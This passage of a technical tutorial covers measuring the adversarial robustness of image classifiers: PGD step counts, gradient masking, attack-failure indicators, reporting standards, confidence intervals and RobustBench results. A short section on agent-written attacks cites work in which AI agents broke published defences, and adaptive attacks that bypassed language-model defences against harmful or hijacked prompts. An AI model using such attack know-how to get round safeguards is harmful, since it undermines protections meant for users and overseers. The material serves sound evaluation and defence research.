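| Ordinary, adversarial | 5.74% | 9.53% |
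| Reinforcement learning | 48.84% | 7.92% |
| Reinforcement learning, adversarial | 46.91% | 22.56% |

The white-box attack is stronger on the first two networks, as it should be, but transferred examples are far stronger on the other two. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone hides adversarial examples without removing them. They present its combination with adversarial training as a real defence, and that network has the highest accuracy on transferred examples. But the white-box attack overestimates its robust accuracy by at least 24 points, so an attack designed for it might lower the accuracy much further.

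The radius was another reason for suspicion. A Euclidean distance of 7 allows a root-mean-square change of about 32 pixel levels across the coordinates, so 56% accuracy without adversarial training should have prompted more tests.

Zou and colleagues also ran AutoAttack. After its Auto-PGD attack with cross-entropy, accuracy was 16.71% for the reinforcement-learning network and 15.42% for the ordinary one. This test may have used a different perturbation limit from the PGD test, since AutoAttack appears weaker than PGD on the ordinary network. For each of the four networks, the accuracies reported after AutoAttack's second and third attacks are identical, so the reported figures are probably running totals. If so, Square Attack lowered each network's accuracy by a further 1.8 to 3.0 points, well above the 0.2 points at which AutoAttack prints a warning.

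### How much the number of steps can matter

A search can also fail on a network with informative gradients because it stops too early. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 42 pretrained vision networks. They trained a linear classifier on each network's image features for 100 ImageNet classes and used a fixed set of 994 images. The L-infinity radius ε was 0.375/255, less than half a pixel level. For each number of steps, they ran PGD with step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10, using five restarts for each step size.

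Their main measure is the share of images, among those the network classified correctly before the attack, on which the true class still outscores the original runner-up. This differs from accuracy because a third class may have overtaken both.

Going from 10 steps to 100 lowered this share by 27.7 points for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and by only 1.7 points for DINO ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture but learned its features without labels. The median share across the 42 networks fell from 48.71% to 33.89%. The 10-step attack's limited reach can't fully explain these drops, because ten steps of ε/4 can move a pixel between any two points in the ball.

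Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Auto-PGD and cross-entropy in a Euclidean ball of radius 0.25, this time counting any wrong class as a success. The table gives the share of originally correct images that six of the networks still classified correctly under attack.

| Network | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 74.0% | 55.7% |
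| ConvNeXt-Small | 55.5% | 28.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21.2% | 7.8% |

ResNet-18 appears less robust than both ConvNeXt networks after ten attack steps but leads both by at least ten points after 100, so an evaluator who relied on the shorter attack would have chosen the wrong network.

The share surviving a short attack gave no hint of how far it would fall. In the main Euclidean test, its rank correlation with the fall between 10 and 200 steps was −0.006. A quantity that the team calls drift did much better, with a correlation of 0.811. For an L-infinity ball it is

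drift = (fall in margin under PGD − fall in margin under FGSM) / (ε‖g‖₁),

where g is the gradient of the margin at the original image, so the denominator is the fall that the linear approximation predicts.

Drift can distinguish between failed attacks that reach the same final margin. For example, suppose images A and B both have a margin of 1.5 and a predicted fall of 1. On A, one step lowers the margin by 0.4 and ten steps lower it by 0.9. On B, the margin falls by 0.9 after one step and no further after ten. Both images survive with a margin of 0.6, but A has a drift of 0.5 and B has none. The attack on A gained a lot by following the changing gradient, so more steps may lower the margin further.

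On the DeiT3 network, Huang and colleagues compared images of both kinds that had similar margins and similar results after the short attack. Eleven of the 12 images like B survived 200 steps, compared with six of the 18 images like A. These samples are small, but the pattern also held across whole networks. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 steps, and the 11 with the highest drift were all among them. Choosing 11 networks by their ten-step survival would have found five of the 17.

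Drift therefore helps an evaluator decide where to use more computation. Attacking all 42 networks took 2.15 GPU-hours with 10 steps and 41.03 with 200. But low drift doesn't prove that the short attack was sufficient, and even 200 steps weren't always enough. In the Euclidean test, ViT-B/16's accuracy under attack was 8.2% after 200 steps and 5.9% after 500.

Most of the 42 networks had ordinary training. When the team compared four robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the robust ones lost no accuracy as the attack increased from 10 to 200 steps. However, the radius was small and those networks already had large margins.

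### Reading the path of an attack

The path of a single run can reveal problems that the final result does not show, but the path is easy to misread. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compares 20-step PGD runs on an ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones, trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The runs were recorded on 3,000 correctly classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

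At ε = 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, and similar robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. At ε = 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule compares the ε = 0.1 loss curves with the ε = 0.2 accuracies and concludes that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a network is. His comparison shows only that a loss curve at one radius can't predict accuracy at another.

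His results on gradient direction are more useful for diagnosis. Cosine similarity is 1 when two successive gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. At the first step, the similarity averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, although their accuracies at ε = 0.1 were close. On the ordinary network, the similarity fell during the run, but PGD still made it misclassify all 10,000 test images.

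Unstable gradients are therefore not enough to establish masking. Zou and colleagues measured a similarity of about −0.2 on their reinforcement-learning network and 0.8 on the ordinary one, and they treat this difference as the cause of PGD's failure. But a negative value can also mean that each step overshoots a peak and the next turns back. Smaller steps or smoothed gradients would help to distinguish overshooting from masking.

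Evaluators usually plot the average loss over many images, so the curve can also look flat while the attack is still improving on some of them. Suppose the loss has stopped rising on 95 of 100 images but still rises by 0.1 per step on the other five. The average then rises by only 0.005 per step. Counting the images whose best loss improved during the last tenth of the run is a safer check.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six automatic indicators:

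- *Unavailable gradients*: the gradient is zero or missing, so the attack can't move.
- *Unstable predictions*: the network's output varies at random, and the attack needs to average over draws.
- *Silent success*: the run passes through a misclassified point but returns one that the network classifies correctly.
- *Incomplete optimisation*: the attack is still making progress when it stops.
- *Transfer failure*: the attack fools the model that supplied its gradients but not the defended model.
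- *Unconstrained attack failure*: the attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

Each indicator has a corresponding fix. Fixing silent success takes only a change to the code, so it makes sense to do that first. Incomplete optimisation requires more steps or larger ones. A transfer failure often means that the attacker left out part of the defence when computing the gradients, and the fix is to include that part or approximate it with BPDA. If an unconstrained attack fails although the gradients are available, the evaluator should try a different loss.

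### When every test passes

The tests can all pass even though the evaluation is wrong. Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, provide a well-documented example of how little a clean result may show. They studied a small simulated quantum model that looks for false data in artificial power-grid measurements. They trained five versions of it with ten seeds each and tested one example per trained model for gradient masking. Each example had to meet four conditions:

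1. Forty steps of PGD at ε = 3, which is 20 times the largest radius in the evaluation, fool the model.
2. An attack that estimates gradients from random changes to the input doesn't reach a higher loss than PGD.
3. The reported loss never falls as the radius grows.
4. PGD reaches a higher loss than a random change of the permitted size.

All 50 examples met all four conditions. The third was certain to hold, because the evaluation carried forward the best attack from any smaller radius. Carrying attacks forward is a sound way to compute robust accuracy, but it hides failures of the search. Only 40 of the cases were distinct, because one version's results repeated another's. In five of those 40, the separate PGD runs reached a lower loss at a larger radius. An evaluator should therefore test the separate runs before combining them.

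The audit was also small, covering only 40 of the 800 distinct model-input pairs that the evaluation attacked. Even if the 40 were a random sample, a clean result would be compatible with failures on up to about 7% of the pairs. The attacks took only ten steps and used no random restarts. Friedewald and colleagues state that passing these checks isn't evidence of worst-case robustness.

Checks for a failed search can miss failures even on a larger sample. A very large box usually contains easy counterexamples, so an attack can succeed at high ε and still miss a small misclassified region at the radius of interest. Such a region can also exist when the loss has levelled off and different attacks agree. Gowal and colleagues used exhaustive search to find an adversarial image that ten long PGD runs had missed.

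Some programming mistakes also go unnoticed. If the code applies the radius to normalised pixels, making the box too small, accuracy still falls as ε grows, the loss still levels off, and Square Attack gives similar results to PGD because both search the same small box. Measuring the size of the perturbations in the original pixel units would reveal the mistake.

### Attacks written by AI agents

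Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) has since tested whether language models can do that analysis, using 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples. The L-infinity radius is 8/255 for colour images and 0.3 for MNIST. An attack counts as successful if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its original value.

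The agent works in four stages. The table shows the number of published defences, out of 51, for which each stage succeeded with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on these defences in that version of the benchmark.

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find a useful direction with FGSM | 13 |
| Complete a PGD attack | 11 |

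Many of the losses after the first stage came from gradient masking. Nearly all the failures at the second stage involved a non-differentiable component with no obvious replacement. At the third stage, the agent had a nonzero gradient that gave no useful direction. In one case, it had written its own gradient function, which returned the sum of the pixels. The agent never found the right repair for defences whose misleading gradients remained at the last stage.

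Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences, but only six of the 51 published ones. Part of the difference comes from old software, since no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because it may only mean that the agent couldn't run the code.

A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the simplified ones. Several agents together broke 37% and 87%. These results are for 2025 models, and current ones can probably do better.

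Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that bypassed 12 recent defences against harmful or hijacked prompts. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and the paper argues that such automated research should become the minimum standard for testing a defence. Neither result concerns images in an L-infinity ball, where the attacker can change every pixel's value continuously.

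An evaluator can already add an agent's attack to the set. The agent should have the defence's full code, and its candidates need the same confirmation as any others.

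## Reporting and judging a robust accuracy figure

Accuracy under attack is only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, so the evaluator should publish enough detail for others to repeat the attacks and look for weaknesses in them.

### What to report

The exact radius can matter. An early copy of RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, notes which entries used a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255. A reader who sees only "about 0.03" can't tell which of the two the attacks used.

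A robust accuracy figure also depends on how the attacks are combined. Gonçalves and colleagues define "ensemble accuracy" as the worst case for each image over no attack, FGSM, PGD run at two lengths, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. This definition makes clear that the figure is not an average and that every attack in the ensemble relies on gradients.

The evaluator should also report the accuracy without any attack, preferably next to that of an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models averaged 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images, about 7.6 percentage points lower than the ordinary networks.

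### A complete report and a one-line claim

The next table describes an evaluation of an invented CIFAR-10 network.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained once with training seed 3; weights and checksum published |
| Preprocessing | Pixels divided by 255; the network itself subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation |
| Test inputs | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
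| Feasible box | Every pixel within 8/255 of the original and between 0 and 1; fractional pixel levels allowed |
| Attack 1 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps, one random start |
| Attack 2 | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR, nine targets, 100 steps and one random start for each |
| Attack 3 | PGD, margin loss, step size 2/255, 100 steps, ten random starts |
| Attack 4 | Frank-Wolfe, margin loss, γ = 2/(2 + t), 100 steps, one random start |
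| Attack 5 | Square Attack, margin loss, 5,000 queries, one start |
| Attack seeds | 0 to 9 for attack 3, and 0 for the others |
| Combination | Each attack runs on the images that survived the earlier ones; one success breaks an image |
| Precision | 32-bit arithmetic; a separate program confirms each point and requires a margin below −0.0001 |
| Software | Library versions, processor type and attack code published |
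| Checks | Accuracy of 73.1% at 4/255, 20.4% at 16/255 and 0% at 128/255; doubling the steps of attacks 1 to 4 broke none of 1,000 surviving images |
| Saved points | 3,340 confirmed counterexamples, each with its image number, attack and margin |

The results show how many images each attack added.

| Stage | Newly broken | Still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,160 already wrong | 8,840 | 88.40% |
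| Attack 1 | 2,990 | 5,850 | 58.50% |
| Attack 2 | 338 | 5,512 | 55.12% |
| Attack 3 | 9 | 5,503 | 55.03% |
| Attack 4 | 2 | 5,501 | 55.01% |
| Attack 5 | 1 | 5,500 | 55.00% |

Nine of the saved points are no longer misclassified after they are rounded to whole pixel levels, so the robust accuracy is 55.09% if the attacker has to supply 8-bit images.

Suppose the network's developers had instead published only the sentence "Our defence keeps 63.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD." They had run ten steps of size 1/255 with cross-entropy, starting from each original image. That short attack missed 820 images that the full set broke, but a reader couldn't tell this from the sentence. It also omits the radius, so the figure could refer to a much smaller box.

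A reader with the complete version can check the 55.00% without trusting the attacks. They can load the 3,340 saved points, confirm that each lies in its box, and run the network once on each. If the network misclassifies all of them and the 1,160 original images, its robust accuracy on this test set is at most 55.00%.

The attack settings help the reader judge how much lower the true value might be. The last three attacks together broke only 12 images, so more runs of the same kinds would probably make little difference. But 5,500 images are still undecided because the evaluator didn't run a verifier, so the result is best described as "55.00% accuracy under these five attacks". Khan and colleagues likewise call their classifiers' robustness empirical rather than certified.

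The complete version also says little about the training method, since it covers only one trained network.

### Sampling error and weak attacks

A test set is a sample of the images a network might meet, so its accuracy can differ from the accuracy over all such images. If n randomly chosen images give an accuracy of p, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 55% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±1.0 for 10,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. Samples of about 1,000 are common. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes running AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model.

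The formula doesn't account for counterexamples that the attack missed. If a network's true robust accuracy over all images is 50%, but the attack misses the counterexamples for another 5% of images, the measured accuracy will be about 55%, however large the sample is.

| Images tested | Typical result | Does the interval contain the true 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% ± 9.8 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 55% ± 3.1 | No |
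| 10,000 | 55% ± 1.0 | No |

Sampling error can make measured robust accuracy too high or too low, but a weak attack can only make it too high. Testing more images reduces the sampling error but not the error from the weak attack, so the confidence interval narrows around a value that is too high.

Published results contain both kinds of error. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four robust ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images at a radius of 4/255. A ResNet-101 had 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The 4.3-point gap comes from the difference between the attacks, so testing more images with PGD wouldn't remove it.

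For a larger classifier, Swin-L, the same table lists 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while RobustBench lists 59.56%. The difference here is likely due to the sample of images. The interval for 62.3% on 1,000 images is ±3.0 points, and Swin-L's accuracy without an attack was also slightly higher on these images than on RobustBench (79.7% against 78.92%).

A small sample can make a weaker attack look stronger. In a tutorial by Croce and colleagues, Auto-PGD with two losses reduced the Carmon model's accuracy to 52% on 50 images. The full AutoAttack left 59.53% on the whole test set. The interval for 50 images is about ±14 points, so the two figures are compatible. Accuracy under attack is a guaranteed upper limit on robust accuracy only for the images the evaluator attacked.

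### When a one-point difference means something

Suppose defence A has 55% accuracy under attack and defence B has 54%. If the evaluators used separate samples of 10,000 images, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±1.4 points, so chance could explain the one-point gap.

Testing both defences on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let m be the number of images that only one defence gets right under attack, and d the difference between the numbers each gets right. If the defences are equally good, d will typically be about √m, and a value above 2√m is unlikely to be due to chance.

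On 10,000 test images, a difference of one percentage point in robust accuracy is a difference of 100 images. If network A alone survives the attack on 550 images and network B alone on 450, then m, the number of images on which exactly one network survives, is 1,000. The difference between the counts, d, is 100, which is larger than 2√m, about 63, so the difference is probably real for these two networks. If the counts are 1,550 and 1,450, d is still 100 but 2√m is about 110, and the difference could be chance. With 1,000 test images and counts of 55 and 45, the difference is still one point, but d is only 10 and 2√m is 20, so it could also be chance.

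This test assumes that the attacks come equally close to the true robust accuracy of both networks. If they miss counterexamples for 3% of images on A and 1% on B, then B is actually more robust by one point. The evaluator should therefore run the full set of attacks on both networks, plus any attack designed for either defence.

To show that one training method is better than another, the evaluator also needs several networks trained with each. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-100 of 22.68% ± 0.25 for one method and 22.93% ± 0.10 for another. The difference of 0.25 percentage points equals the first method's spread. Evaluators should state whether a "±" covers variation across training seeds, attack seeds or test images.

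Training many networks may take too much computation. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained one network for each setting of an activation function, the nonlinear function that a network's units apply. They warn that results may vary between training runs. Their main finding is that robustness rises and then falls across dozens of settings, a pattern that one lucky run could hardly produce. A one-point difference in robust accuracy between two neighbouring settings would be much weaker evidence.

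### RobustBench and its leading results

RobustBench makes figures from different papers comparable by fixing the radius and the attacks. Croce and colleagues accept a model only if it meets three conditions:

- its gradients are generally not zero;
- it always gives the same output for the same image;
- it doesn't solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test for them is reliable. They prefer a shorter list with trustworthy figures, even though the rules may exclude some good defences.

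Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained network with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers can temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified. They also mark models trained on extra data. A separate column shows the worst-case accuracy across AutoAttack and any other attacks.

The table gives the top three models for each dataset in Croce and colleagues' downloadable collection. The software index Ecosyste.ms copied it in August 2025 and lists its last update as 31 March 2025.

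| Dataset and radius | Model | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson, WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Xu, MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Liu, Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
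| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini, MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* found no CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard newer than 2024, so the leading models there had probably not changed. The best CIFAR-10 figure in late 2020 was 65.87%, so the record rose by about eight points in four years and then stalled, at least on this leaderboard.

However, *VanillaBench* ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10. It gives Amini's model 75.28%, the figure under AutoAttack alone. The 73.10% in the table is probably the worst case over all attacks, which would put the model behind Bartoldson's. If so, other attacks fooled the model on at least 218 images where AutoAttack failed, and the ranking depends on how the attacks are combined.

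The 0.12-point lead on ImageNet is too small to matter. The standard command for testing ImageNet models uses 5,000 images, so the lead is a difference of six images.

The collection may also leave out stronger ImageNet models, since some developers don't want their networks in it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims to beat the previous L-infinity record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points, using a much larger network and training set. If the previous record was Liu's 59.56%, the new figure would be about 71%.

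### Criticism of the L-infinity ball

The main objection to all these figures is that real attackers don't have to stay inside the ball. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it, cover part of it or choose another picture. A limit of 8 levels per pixel only matters to an attacker who needs the image to look almost the same. Croce and colleagues accept that a good result on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in use, because the ball may not represent realistic threats.

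Networks trained to be robust inside the ball can also be less accurate than ordinary networks on images outside it. In the same tutorial, Croce and colleagues test four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained for L-infinity robustness classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unusually bad case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average over many kinds of image corruption.

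A high robust accuracy also doesn't mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust classifiers strongly disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers about half the time, but the design guarantees an average of 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers can match each answer. Better evidence comes from 17 other RobustBench models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

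Defenders of the L-infinity ball reply that it provides a precise and repeatable test. Anyone can check whether an image lies in the ball by subtracting the original image from it, and a saved counterexample stays valid. Tests of "realistic" changes are harder to repeat because evaluators must first agree on which changes are realistic and whether each one preserves the true class. The ball also gives verifiers an exact statement to prove.

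This reply justifies using the ball to compare defences and attacks, but not treating 73.71% as the share of real attacks that a network would withstand. An evaluator who cares about a particular use should also test the changes an attacker could make there, and report those results separately.

### Vision-language models

The same box can constrain attacks on vision-language models, which process images together with text. The attacker keeps the text fixed and changes the pixels with PGD or Frank-Wolfe, but the loss depends on the model's output.

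CLIP, for example, scores how well an image matches each of several captions. With one caption per class, these scores take the place of the usual class scores, so the margin and its loss work as before. A model that writes answers has no such margin. The attacker can instead choose a target text and maximise

log p(first word) + log p(second word) + … + log p(last word),

where each probability depends on the image, the prompt and the target words before it. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which may be parts of words.

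For these models, the evaluator also has to report the prompts or captions, how the model chooses words, and what counts as a successful attack. Requiring the exact target text gives a lower success rate than accepting any wrong answer. If the model picks words at random, the same image may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, as with a randomised defence.
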